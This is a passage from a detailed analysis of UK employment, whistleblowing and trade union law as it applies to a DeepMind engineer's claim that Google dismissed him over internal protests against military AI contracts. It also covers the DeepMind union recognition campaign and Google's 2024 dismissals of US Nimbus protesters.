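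### Students and companies

Google will probably stress that Miller was an academic. The tribunal thought a university should be ready to withstand criticism when its academics speak lawfully about their own subjects. A technology company does not exist to host political argument, and an AI engineer's job does not normally include commenting on Gaza. The courts take the nature of the job into account. In Page's case against the Lord Chancellor, Lord Justice Peter Jackson said that Page had misunderstood "the responsibilities of a judge as a public servant", according to Law & Religion UK's *Is opposition to single parent and same-sex adoption compatible with judicial office?*.

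In most other respects, the engineer's conduct seems easier to defend than Miller's. Miller spoke in public and criticised identifiable student organisations, whose members had much less power than a professor. The engineer's reported flyers circulated internally and criticised one of the world's largest companies. He is not reported to have managed the people who received them. The question "Is your paycheck worth this?" challenges colleagues personally, and some may have found it insulting, but it doesn't single anyone out.

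In *Miller*, the EAT looked closely at how the professor had defined his belief, which could help Google. His attacks on Zionism repeated that belief almost word for word, but his remarks about students fell outside it. If a tribunal reads the engineer's belief as narrowly, Google may not have to justify its actions under *Higgs*.

### What Google's policies and HR notes would settle

Much of the belief claim could depend on how Google worded its internal rules on leaflets, posters and forums. Employees would know what to expect from a written ban on all unauthorised leaflets, but a general requirement to be respectful would be a weaker basis for dismissal, because an engineer could reasonably think that a factual accusation against the company met it. The tribunal would also want to know whether Google had shown him the rule and warned him that he could be dismissed for breaking it.

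How Google enforced the rules may matter more. If employees regularly left flyers for charity runs or social clubs in the same kitchens and nobody stopped them, Google could hardly claim that it objected to leafleting itself. The best comparison would be a flyer on an equally divisive subject, such as one supporting Israel. Norman's concession about pro-Zionist remarks helped Miller in the same way. In *Kong* the tribunal also noted that the bank had not dismissed other people for similarly robust language, but it attributed the difference to Harding's distress rather than to the managers' view of the disclosures.

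According to Sofia Liguori, Google deleted articles containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language". Google might rely on that policy and present it as a rule about tone. But an employee can hardly report a suspected genocide without using the word, and under *Martin* even intemperate language should not normally remove a worker's protection. The tribunal would need to know whether Google also deleted the word from posts about other conflicts.

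The notes of the HR meetings are likely to be the most important documents. If they show that HR discouraged him from linking Google UK to the war in Gaza, they would be strong evidence that Google objected to his message. Records of complaints about blocked corridors, upset colleagues or time away from work, along with an offer to hear his concerns in another way, would support Google. Notes written before the later flyers would be more convincing than an explanation written after he left.

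The tribunal would also have to establish who decided that he should go and what that person knew. In *Kong*, the tribunal took account of the head of HR's motives because she had acted as an investigating manager and had set out to bring about the dismissal. It did not attribute Harding's motives to the bank, although her complaints had started the process. A hostile email from someone in HR who helped make the decision would therefore help the engineer more than one from an offended colleague. If Google maintains that he resigned, it may say that nobody decided he should go.

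## Dismissal or resignation, and what a tribunal could award

If Google maintains that the engineer resigned, the tribunal will have to decide how his job ended before it considers whether Google acted fairly. Most of any compensation also depends on this, because he can recover little or no lost pay if he chose to leave.

### What counts as a dismissal

Under section 95 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employer dismisses an employee by ending the contract, with or without notice, or by letting a fixed-term contract run out without renewing it. An employee who ends the contract has resigned, but the Act treats the resignation as a dismissal if the employer's conduct entitled the employee to leave without notice. Lawyers call this constructive dismissal, and it requires a serious breach of contract by the employer.

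If Google gave the engineer notice in September and he then gave notice to leave sooner, the Act would still count this as a dismissal by Google. No report mentions such an exchange. Computer Weekly writes that Google "formally dismissed" him, which suggests a letter or at least a clear statement. That is hard to reconcile with NDTV's *AI engineer says Google fired him after protest over Israel deals*, which reports that the company concluded he had resigned.

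If Google denies dismissing the engineer, he has to prove that it did. He only needs to show that this is more likely than not.

### How tribunals read a resignation

The leading case on disputed resignations is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023). Omar supervised advice sessions at a legal advice centre. On 19 February 2020, during an argument with his line manager about his holiday dates, he swore at her and said something that both of them took as a resignation. According to the centre, he had already resigned twice that month, and each time she had told him to calm down and not accepted the resignation.

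That afternoon Omar and the manager met the chief executive, and Omar says they agreed they could carry on working together. Two days later the chief executive told Omar that the manager could not work with him after all, so his resignation would stand. Omar agreed to put the resignation in writing but instead sent an email retracting it.

The employment tribunal held that Omar had resigned. Judge Stout allowed his appeal and ordered a fresh hearing because the tribunal had not established what Omar said, how he seemed when he said it, or what happened at the afternoon meeting.

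Stout drew a single test from the earlier cases. The tribunal asks whether a reasonable bystander in the position of the person who heard the words would have understood them as a resignation, and whether the speaker appeared really to intend one. Stating an intention to resign in future is not enough. The speaker's intention counts only if he communicated it. The employer's understanding is evidence but does not settle the question. If it did, Stout reasoned, an opportunistic employer could use an employee's rash words to get rid of him when it could not have fairly dismissed him.

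An employee who really intended to resign cannot take it back unless the employer agrees. The tribunal can consider what happened afterwards, but only as evidence of how things appeared when the employee spoke. A retraction within the hour may suggest that the employee never meant to resign, while one a month later looks more like a change of mind. Anger does not automatically cancel a resignation, and in several of the cases Stout reviewed, the courts held angry employees to their notice.

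According to NDTV, the engineer lost his job after meetings with a manager. His denial that he resigned "voluntarily" leaves open the possibility that he said or signed something under pressure. Each of these invented versions would fit the reports:

- He told the manager that he could not go on working for a company that supplied the Israeli army. On its own, that is a protest or a warning about the future, and probably not a resignation.
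- He said "I quit" during an argument and wrote the next morning that he had not meant it. Under *Omar* this could go either way, depending on how he had behaved and how the manager responded.
- He submitted a resignation letter after several days' thought. Written notice normally suggests care, so Google would probably win, unless the manager had told him to resign or be dismissed. Tribunals treat a resignation forced by that kind of threat as a dismissal.
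- He refused to promise that he would stop distributing flyers, and Google treated his refusal as a resignation. Disobeying an instruction may be misconduct, but it does not end the contract. If Google then stopped employing him, it dismissed him.

The engineer could also argue constructive dismissal as a fallback, but he should do so explicitly. Omar included it in his claim, but the tribunal rejected it because he had not argued that he resigned in response to a serious breach of contract. The engineer would have to identify the breach and show that he resigned because of it. Foxglove describes only a "strong impression" that HR discouraged certain communications, which sounds too mild to qualify. A threat to dismiss him for expressing a protected belief would be a much stronger basis for the claim.

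If the manager offered him a deal to leave, section 111A of the Act would normally prevent either side from using that conversation as evidence in an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, which relies on the general test of fairness. The rule does not apply if he argues that Google dismissed him for whistleblowing, and the tribunal can relax it if someone behaved improperly.

### If he resigned

If the tribunal finds that he resigned and was not constructively dismissed, his unfair dismissal claim fails, including any argument that Google dismissed him for whistleblowing. His complaints about earlier treatment, such as HR warning him off the subject, could still proceed as claims of whistleblowing detriment or belief discrimination.

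These claims would be worth much less. He could seek compensation for injury to feelings, meaning the distress the treatment caused, but he would struggle to recover pay he lost by choosing to leave. The claims might also be too late. In the discrimination claim, he can argue that the meetings and the dismissal were one continuing course of conduct, so the time limit ran from the end of it. If there was no dismissal, the time limit would run from the last meeting or other hostile act, and nobody has published that date.

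### Whether a dismissal was fair

If Google dismissed him, it has to show its main reason. Under section 98, that reason must be the employee's conduct, capability or redundancy, a legal bar on continuing the work, or "some other substantial reason" that could justify dismissal. Google would most likely rely on conduct, such as distributing flyers against instructions. A breakdown in trust might count as another substantial reason.

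The tribunal then asks whether Google acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient for dismissal. In a conduct case, the managers must have genuinely believed, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, that he did what they accused him of. Google should normally have told him the accusation, heard his answer and offered him an appeal. For anything short of gross misconduct, it should ordinarily have warned him first. Under the Act, the tribunal must consider Google's size and administrative resources, so Google could hardly excuse a poor procedure by saying it lacked the staff.

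A dismissal is fair if it falls within what DavidsonMorris' *Section 98 Employment Rights Act Explained (2026)* and other guides call the "band of reasonable responses", even if the judge would have acted differently in Google's place. If one reasonable employer might dismiss a man who kept leafleting after a clear instruction to stop, and another might give him a final warning, either response would be fair. This test is easier for employers to meet than the proportionality test in belief cases, so the same dismissal could be fair under section 98 and still discriminatory.

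Google takes a risk by arguing that he resigned. A company that believes an employee has resigned has no reason to investigate him, hold a hearing or offer an appeal. If the tribunal finds that Google dismissed him, Google may not have followed any procedure that it can defend. It can argue in the alternative that any dismissal was fair, but it would need records showing that managers considered his conduct at the time.

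### Length of service

In autumn 2025, employees still needed two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. If the employer gives no notice, the legal minimum notice counts towards the two years under the Act. That minimum is one week for someone with less than two years' service, so an employee dismissed without notice three days short of two years would qualify.

The engineer needs no minimum service to claim that Google dismissed him for whistleblowing, but his length of service affects who has to prove the reason. With two years' service, he would need only to produce some evidence that whistleblowing was the reason, and Google would then have to prove its own reason for dismissing him. With less, he would have to prove that whistleblowing was the main reason.

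In 2013 Parliament added another exception, which the published accounts of the case do not mention. Under section 108(4), an employee does not need two years' service if the main reason for the dismissal "is, or relates to, the employee's political opinions or affiliation". The exception lets the tribunal apply the ordinary fairness test, but does not itself make the dismissal unfair.

Google's best argument against the belief claim may be that the engineer's views on Israel were political opinions, not a philosophical belief, as the tribunal held in the *Lloyds* case. But if Google dismissed him because of those views, the exception would let him claim ordinary unfair dismissal without two years' service. Google could reply that it objected only to his conduct in leafleting, though he could argue that this reason still "relates to" his political opinions.

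### Time limits

He had to bring his unfair dismissal claim within three months, beginning with the day his employment ended. If it ended on 1 September 2025, the last day to claim was 30 November. If it ended on 31 October, the last day was 30 January 2026. Contacting Acas in time extends the deadline. A tribunal can accept a late unfair dismissal claim only if it was not reasonably practicable to bring it in time and he then acted within a reasonable further period. The test for a late discrimination claim is more generous, because the tribunal can accept one whenever it thinks this "just and equitable". So if he filed late, the tribunal might accept his belief discrimination claim but not his unfair dismissal claim.

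Whistleblowers can also ask for interim relief, an early order that can keep their pay going until the tribunal decides the case. They must apply within seven days of the job ending and show that they are likely to win. No report suggests that the engineer applied.

### Reforms that came too late

The Employment Rights Act 2025 came too late to help him, because his job ended some fifteen months before its changes to unfair dismissal take effect. It became law on 18 December 2025, according to Reed Smith's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025). From 1 January 2027, it reduces the two-year service requirement to six months and removes the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal. Brightmine's *Unfair dismissal compensation cap is removed* confirms that the cap disappears only for employment that ends on or after that date. A tribunal deciding his case in 2027 would still apply the old rules.

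The reforms also include longer time limits for bringing claims. In *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), Faegre Drinker said in June 2026 that it expected most of them to rise from three months to six on 1 October 2026. By then he had brought his claim.

### What he could win

If the tribunal finds that Google unfairly dismissed the engineer, it must first ask whether he wants his job back. It can order reinstatement, which means Google must treat him as if it had never dismissed him, or re-engagement in a comparable job, possibly at another company in the same group. It considers his wishes, whether the order is practicable, and whether he contributed to his dismissal. Google generally could not argue that the order is impracticable because it has already replaced him.

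But the tribunal cannot force Google to comply. If Google refused, it would owe him compensation for unfair dismissal and, unless it proved that compliance was impracticable, a further 26 to 52 weeks' pay. Slaughter and May's *Employment Rates and Limits* (2025) puts this additional award at £18,694 to £37,388, because the law caps the weekly pay used to calculate it. That is a small sum for a company of Google's size. It is also unclear whether he would want to return, since he said he felt he was "betraying humanity" at work.

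Most successful claimants get money instead. Compensation for unfair dismissal has two parts:

- **The basic award** depends on age, length of service and weekly pay. An employee gets one week's pay for each full year worked between the ages of 22 and 40, half a week's for earlier years and one and a half weeks' for later ones. In autumn 2025 the law counted no more than £719 a week.
- **The compensatory award** covers financial loss caused by the dismissal, including lost benefits. The employee must make reasonable efforts to find other work. For ordinary unfair dismissal, the cap was £118,223 or 52 weeks' pay, whichever was lower.

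The cap rose to £123,543 in April 2026, but Katten's *Employment law update* explains that the date of dismissal determines which limits apply, even if the tribunal makes its award years later.

The compensatory award is uncapped if the main reason for dismissal was whistleblowing, and so is compensation for discrimination. A tribunal can also make an award for injury to feelings in claims of discrimination or whistleblowing detriment, but not in unfair dismissal claims, even when the reason for dismissal was whistleblowing. For injury to feelings, Slaughter and May gives a lower band of £1,200 to £12,100 from April 2025, a middle band of £12,100 to £36,400, and a higher band for the most serious cases. If the engineer won on more than one ground, he could not recover the same lost salary twice.

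The tribunal can then adjust the award. If the engineer's own conduct contributed to his dismissal, it can reduce both parts of the unfair dismissal award, as Miller's tribunal did by half. It can also reduce compensation for lost earnings to reflect the chance that Google would have lawfully dismissed him anyway, perhaps after a proper procedure. If he made a protected disclosure but not in good faith, it can take up to 25% off a whistleblowing dismissal award. It can add up to 25% if Google unreasonably ignored the Acas code on disciplinary procedures.

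### A worked example

Every personal detail in this example is invented. An engineer aged 30 earns £160,000 a year and has worked for the company for three full years when it dismisses him in autumn 2025. He is out of work for 18 months despite a proper search, then finds a job at the same salary, so he loses £240,000 in pay. The figures leave out tax, pension, shares and interest.

His basic award is three weeks' pay at £719 a week, or £2,157. For discrimination, the example assumes £15,000 for injury to feelings, near the bottom of the middle band. Each column assumes he wins on that ground alone.

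| | Ordinary unfair dismissal | Whistleblowing dismissal | Belief discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic award | £2,157 | £2,157 | None |
| Lost pay | £118,223 (capped) | £240,000 | £240,000 |
| Injury to feelings | None | None | £15,000 |
| **Total before reduction** | **£120,380** | **£242,157** | **£255,000** |
| **Total after a 50% reduction** | **£119,302** | **£121,079** | **£135,000** |

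For the two dismissal claims, the 50% reduction reflects his own conduct. For discrimination, it reflects an even chance that the company would have lawfully dismissed him anyway, so the reduction applies to lost pay but not to injury to feelings.

Before the 50% reduction, a whistleblowing dismissal is worth about twice as much as an ordinary unfair one. Afterwards they are worth almost the same, because the tribunal applies the cap last under section 124(5). Half of £240,000 is £120,000, still above the cap, so the ordinary claim loses only half of its small basic award. If the tribunal applied the cap first, the ordinary award would fall to about £60,000.

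If he instead finds an equally well-paid job after six months, he loses £80,000, the cap makes no difference, and an ordinary unfair dismissal claim is worth the same as a whistleblowing one. A former DeepMind engineer might well find work that quickly, although publicity about the case could make it harder. If the real engineer worked at Google for less than two years, proving that he was a whistleblower may matter more for whether he can bring an unfair dismissal claim at all than for how much he is awarded.

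### What a tribunal cannot order

Curling, of Foxglove, said Google must "end its support for military forces responsible for war crimes". An employment tribunal cannot order that. It decides what an employer owes a worker and has no power to cancel Project Nimbus, limit what Google sells to Israel or restore the deleted pledge on weapons and surveillance.

In a discrimination case, the tribunal can also recommend steps to reduce the harm to the claimant, such as correcting a reference or removing a warning from his file. It cannot use that power to change Google's rules on internal speech for other employees. If he won, Google could pay him compensation, keep the contract and leave the AI Principles as they are.

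## Union organising, resignation and speaking out after leaving

The engineer's emails urged colleagues to consider joining United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), but none of his three reported claims concerns union activity. Such a claim would have had some advantages, because it requires no minimum length of service and he would not have to define a philosophical belief or identify a law that Google had broken.

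### What a union claim would need

Section 146 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects a worker from any detriment whose sole or main purpose is to deter or punish union membership, or taking part in union activities "at an appropriate time". Under section 152, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was union membership or taking part in such activities. The union must be independent, meaning that the employer does not control it.

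An appropriate time is any time outside working hours, or a time within them when the employer has agreed to union activity. A lunch break normally counts as outside working hours, even in the office. An email to colleagues about UTAW at eight in the evening would have met this condition, but the engineer would have needed Google's consent to send one at eleven in the morning. A tribunal can infer consent from what managers usually allowed, so it would help him if staff used work email all day for clubs and campaigns, although silence from managers is weaker evidence.

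Recruiting members is a union activity, and a recruiter may criticise the employer, since permission to recruit would mean little if it covered only polite remarks. In *Bass Taverns v Burgess*, a 1995 Court of Appeal case, a pub company let a shop steward speak to trainee managers about his union. After he disparaged the company, it removed him from his training role and he resigned. The court held that this was an automatically unfair constructive dismissal.

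The flyers about military AI are harder to classify as union activity. In *Chant v Aquaboats* (1978), a union member organised a petition about unsafe machinery, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was not a union activity merely because a trade unionist had led it. The engineer's petition and flyers would face the same objection unless UTAW had organised them or asked him to distribute them. No report says that it had, or that he was a member.

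His greatest difficulty with a union claim would be Google's reason for acting. Union activity would have to be the main reason, whereas belief discrimination requires only that the belief materially influenced the decision. In the published versions of his account, HR discouraged messages about the AI Principles and Gaza, but there is no mention of HR objecting to the union. That may be why he makes no union claim, though his lawyers have not explained the choice. To add one now, he would probably need the tribunal's permission, and the three-month time limit has long passed.

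The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), published on 21 November, concerns an application by the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite involving Google UK Limited. The committee is the public body that rules on disputes over union recognition. The two unions were therefore organising somewhere in Google's British business around the time the engineer left. Nothing published connects that campaign to his emails, but a union claim would look much stronger if documents showed that managers had discussed the two together.

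### The campaign for recognition at DeepMind

A union can recruit members without the employer's agreement, but it normally needs recognition before it can negotiate for them. Recognition means that the employer agrees to negotiate with the union over the terms of employment of a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit.

The 98% vote behind the recognition request of 5 May 2026 covered only CWU members at DeepMind, and the union has not published how many took part, so the vote does not show what most staff wanted. In the letter requesting recognition, John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said he hoped "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary", according to Computer Weekly. He gave managers ten working days to recognise the CWU and Unite or agree to mediated talks.

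The staff behind the request had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries;
- the return of the deleted pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for individuals to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

The CWU says the wider campaign includes protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

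Google refused voluntary recognition in a letter dated 19 May, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). It offered talks through Acas instead. The news came out on 20 May, the same day as the engineer's tribunal claim. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that the offer opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. Without an extension, it would have ended in mid-June.

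The talks failed. On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. WIRED had seen the application. Chadfield told the magazine that managers had left the talks to HR and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

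Google spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had acted in good faith and had listened "to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". Some staff presumably oppose the union, but none has publicly explained why, and Google has not said how many there are. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that managers at first argued that unions were undemocratic. Her sources were two anonymous DeepMind employees who support the union, so this account of management's argument comes only from the union's side.

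According to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026), Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. A Prospect official can now do in person, with Google's agreement, some of what the engineer did by email in 2025, though access does not entitle the union to negotiate for anyone.

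### Whether there will be a ballot

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's London staff were voting on a union "soon", which seems to describe what the organisers expect. By early December no report had said that the committee had accepted the application, and none gave a date for a ballot. In an email to all UK staff on 12 November, the organisers said only that they expected a ballot in the coming months.

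The Central Arbitration Committee first decides whether an application may proceed, and it accepts most of them, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). It then invites the two sides to agree on the bargaining unit and decides the unit itself if they cannot.

The first step alone can take more than a month. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) in a case between the RMT union and Arriva UK Trains came on 29 May; the union had applied on 22 April. At the same pace, the decision on DeepMind would come around 19 December, so the lack of news in early December is not surprising.

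Disagreement over the bargaining unit could cause a longer delay. UTAW is also seeking recognition for the Wikimedia Foundation's staff in Britain, and those negotiations broke down over who should be in the unit. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) says the committee set a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. For DeepMind, WIRED gave roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn gives 1,200 employees in London. If those figures reflect different ideas of who belongs in the unit, the unions and Google may have to argue about it before anyone votes.

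Recent changes to the law make a ballot easier to reach and to win. Since 6 April 2026 a union no longer has to show that most workers in the unit are likely to support recognition, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. The Act kept the minimum union membership at 10% of the unit but allows ministers to lower it. A union now needs only a simple majority of the votes to win the ballot, whereas previously it also needed the support of at least 40% of everyone in the unit.

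If 600 people voted in a unit of 1,200, the unions would now win with 301 votes, instead of the 480 they would have needed under the old rule. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope for a turnout above 50%, which would make it harder for Google to argue that a small group of activists had spoken for the whole office.

### What Google would have to negotiate

Recognition through the committee obliges an employer to negotiate with the union over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides can agree to negotiate over other subjects, but the committee cannot impose them. If they cannot agree how to conduct the negotiations, the committee can set a binding procedure for meetings and replies, but it cannot make the employer accept the union's demands, even on pay.

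Google described the request in those terms when refusing it. A spokesperson said the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues that staff cannot use the process to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. DeepMind is right about what the law can force Google to negotiate. If the unions won the ballot, Google could refuse to discuss Project Nimbus and still comply with the recognition order.

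The right of moral refusal has a somewhat better chance than the other demands because it concerns an individual employee's work. Google could grant it by moving objectors to other work, without cancelling a contract. The unions might offer something in return during pay talks, or organise a strike to press for it. But the right would limit Google's power over its products only if so many employees refused that the company could not staff a project.

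A strike over military contracts would also face a legal obstacle. In Great Britain, a union has legal protection for calling a strike only if it holds a proper ballot and the strike concerns a trade dispute. The dispute must relate wholly or mainly to matters listed in law, such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work, and the list does not include opposition to a customer's conduct in a war.

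The Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *BBC v Hearn* in 1977. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, because its members opposed apartheid. The court granted an injunction, holding that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a term in its members' contracts excusing them from such broadcasts.

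DeepMind's staff are asking for a term of roughly that kind, so Denning's remark would help them. But in *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation*, a 1982 House of Lords case, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by demanding that the employer write the union's position into the contracts. A strike for an individual right to refuse military work would be easier to defend than a strike to make Google leave Nimbus, so the organisers would need to be careful about what they put on the ballot paper.

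### Sofia Liguori's protest and resignation

Sofia Liguori tried to change Google's policy from inside for about eight months before she stopped work in April 2026. She had joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently through the power grid. She told Breese that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus at the time and learned of its role in Gaza while on maternity leave.

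Soon after she returned in August 2025, she wrote a letter to her immediate colleagues asking how they could "do AI for good" without discussing Nimbus, and called Google complicit in an ongoing genocide. She also asked to put Nimbus on the agenda of a team meeting, and says a senior manager refused. She says she started posting news articles only after that, which Google deleted if they contained the word "genocide".

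She signed the staff letter against the Pentagon agreement in April 2026. According to Biddle, she stopped working the day after the agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. Her resignation took effect on 20 October. In her parting letter to colleagues, she said she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and objected to the race to deploy AI agents as well as to military work.

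Another DeepMind researcher resigned that month over the company's military work. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* (2026) reports that the departing researchers feared AI would select targets too quickly for meaningful human oversight. Liguori shared the engineer's objection to Nimbus, but the October departures were also a response to the Pentagon agreement, which Google signed months after the engineer left.

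### Why her account cannot prove his

Both engineers worked at DeepMind in London in the late summer of 2025, accused Google of complicity in genocide, and say the company tried to restrict how they discussed it. If Google deleted her posts because of a word he also used on his flyers, that makes it more plausible that HR objected to his message.

Liguori's account does not establish what happened to the engineer. A decision to delete a link and a decision to end someone's job may involve different people, rules and records. Breese saw Liguori's letter to her team but relies on Liguori's word for the deletions. It is unclear whether the deletions came before or after the engineer left. His account cannot confirm hers, because no published version of it includes a claim that Google deleted his forum posts. The two accounts may also not be wholly independent, because his claim had been public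 for more than five months when Breese published the interview.

Google could use Liguori's case in its own defence. She accused the company in writing of complicity in genocide, and there is no report that it dismissed or disciplined her. She worked there for about eight months after returning from leave, then resigned. Google could argue that it tolerates this opinion and that the engineer must have lost his job over something else, such as his leafleting.

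That argument has limits too. Liguori wrote to a small team and posted links, whereas the engineer handed out flyers around the offices and took part in a petition. A manager who disliked the message might have ignored it until it reached a larger audience. The tribunal would also need to know whether the people who dealt with the engineer had heard of Liguori.

Her evidence might be most useful for finding other evidence. His lawyers could call her as a witness and ask Google for its policy on "aggressive language" and its records of posts deleted from August to October 2025. The tribunal would learn far more from those records than from either engineer's recollection.

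### The lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but the risk of the company suing her was "different". Her contract contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, in which she promised not to make negative statements about the company. Steinhorn reports her saying that she looked into other leading AI laboratories and found none with such a restrictive clause.

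Her resignation led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that Google would no longer impose such restrictions on new employees after they leave, but had not changed existing contracts. In the same week, according to Breese, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. By 1 December, Steinhorn had reported that Google wanted to amend existing contracts as well.

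These reports are compatible if Google announced its policy first and planned to amend the contracts later. Until it does, former staff are relying on an executive's assurance, which Google has not published in full. They could cite it in their defence if Google sued them, but a signed amendment would protect them better. As Breese reports it, the assurance applies to people who have left and does not cover what current employees may write on an internal forum, which is what the engineer's case is about.

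Even an enforceable clause could not have prevented a protected disclosure. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that whistleblowers remain protected from retaliation after they leave. But much of what a former employee might want to say is opinion, such as "Google should not work with armies", which whistleblowing law would not protect and a clause against negative statements would cover.

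If the engineer signed the same clause, speaking to the Guardian in May 2026, almost six months before Google's assurance, was riskier than it appeared at the time. That risk might be one reason he withheld his name. The assurance should now cover him as a former UK employee, although a private settlement of his claim could include a new promise not to speak out.

### Leafleting, organising, refusing work and resigning

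An employee who objects to a military contract can act on that objection in several ways. The legally safest options are not always the ones that influence the company most.

| Action | Legal protection | Power over company decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Leafleting | Only if the leaflet contains a protected disclosure, expresses a protected belief or forms part of union activity at an appropriate time | Depends on how many colleagues or journalists take up the issue |
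| Organising a union | Strong for joining and recruiting, within the limits on time | A right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays after recognition, and the possibility of a lawful strike |
| Refusing work | Weak for one person, unless the instruction is unlawful or the refusal expresses a protected belief | Small for one person, potentially large for a whole team |
| Resigning | No dismissal claim unless the employer's breach of contract forced the employee out | Costs the employer a skilled worker and may attract publicity |

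Refusing work is riskier than the campaign's talk of moral refusal might suggest, because English law gives employees no general right to decline a lawful task for reasons of conscience. Lillian Ladele, a London registrar who refused to conduct same-sex civil partnerships because of her Christian faith, lost in the Court of Appeal in 2009 and at the European Court of Human Rights in 2013. A DeepMind engineer would have a better argument than she did, because avoiding military work does not deny a service to a protected group. The engineer would still have to persuade a tribunal that Google could reasonably have given the task to someone else. There are no reports that the claimant in the DeepMind case refused any work.

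Union organising has the clearest protection, and recognition of the union would extend it. Members of a recognised union are entitled to reasonable time off, which can be unpaid, for union activities during working hours. If Google had recognised UTAW in 2025, the engineer could more easily have shown that he recruited at an appropriate time.

Even supporters of the union disagree about how much power these actions give staff. Employees told Steinhorn that because DeepMind's researchers are so hard to replace, the company worries about losing them and has made no layoffs in years. Liguori said AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance. But according to Nolan, current and former Google employees think layoffs have weakened their position. The organisers seem to regard their leverage as temporary, since they want a union before companies can claim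 that AI has made researchers replaceable.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct power over such decisions, and could only point out a problem and make a controversial project too damaging to continue. That fits Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 and what happened after Liguori left. Google dropped the clause within weeks, because it lost little by doing so and keeping the clause was attracting bad publicity. It has not given up Nimbus or the Pentagon agreement, which bring in revenue and bind it to governments. Liguori had been part of the union campaign, and by resigning she gave up her vote in any ballot.

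## Google's 2024 dismissals and protest at work under US law

About a year and a half before the engineer left DeepMind, Google dismissed some 50 workers in the United States after protests against the same contract, Project Nimbus. Several of them have sued, and their cases have publicly revealed more about how Google has treated Nimbus critics than the London claim has so far. But the US protests went well beyond handing out flyers, and American law gives dissenting employees different rights than British law does.

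### The sit-ins of April 2024

Staff had petitioned against Nimbus since 2021. Computer Weekly reported that more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers signed an open letter that October, all anonymously because they feared retaliation. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign that organised the 2024 protests, said it had not heard from any executive in three years.

On 16 April 2024, employees staged sit-ins lasting nearly ten hours in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and streamed them online. *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024) also mentions a protest in Seattle.

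Legal Newsline describes the Sunnyvale protest, based on a later court ruling. More than a dozen employees went to the floor where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has his office. The office was unlocked and he was out. A few of them taped a banner inside his window reading "Thomas Kurian, Drop Project Nimbus", and other signs read "no AI for military" and "end worker retaliation". Security staff asked the group to move to a common area two floors down. About ten people left immediately, while five stayed and read their demands to the livestream. At about 3.30 pm security staff put the five on leave and told them to be out by 5.30. At 7 pm they again refused to leave, and police arrested them. Police also arrested four people who would not leave the New York office.

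Google dismissed 28 employees the following evening. It accused protesters of "physically impeding other employees' work and preventing them from accessing our facilities", and said it had investigated each person individually. It later dismissed about 20 more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in an email to staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

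Some of the dismissed workers say they did not take part in the protest. One New York software engineer, a leader in the Alphabet Workers Union, said he watched it for 25 minutes around noon, when a guard asked for his badge, and for about five minutes that afternoon. The next evening he received an email saying that he had broken the code of conduct and harassed employees. Nobody from HR had asked him anything, according to The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024).

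Mezha retells a similar interview from The Verge, possibly with the same man. In that version, he talked with people who were handing out flyers, came back at about 5 pm and finished the day on a nearby couch. This was much less disruptive than blocking a corridor, but Google could more easily have mistaken him for a participant.

Google told Berger that all 28 were "definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings", and said it had video and complaints from colleagues to prove it. It has not published evidence about each person. Two protesters told Alba and Love that security staff had scanned only some people's badges, so it was unclear how Google had identified the rest.

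### The labour board complaint

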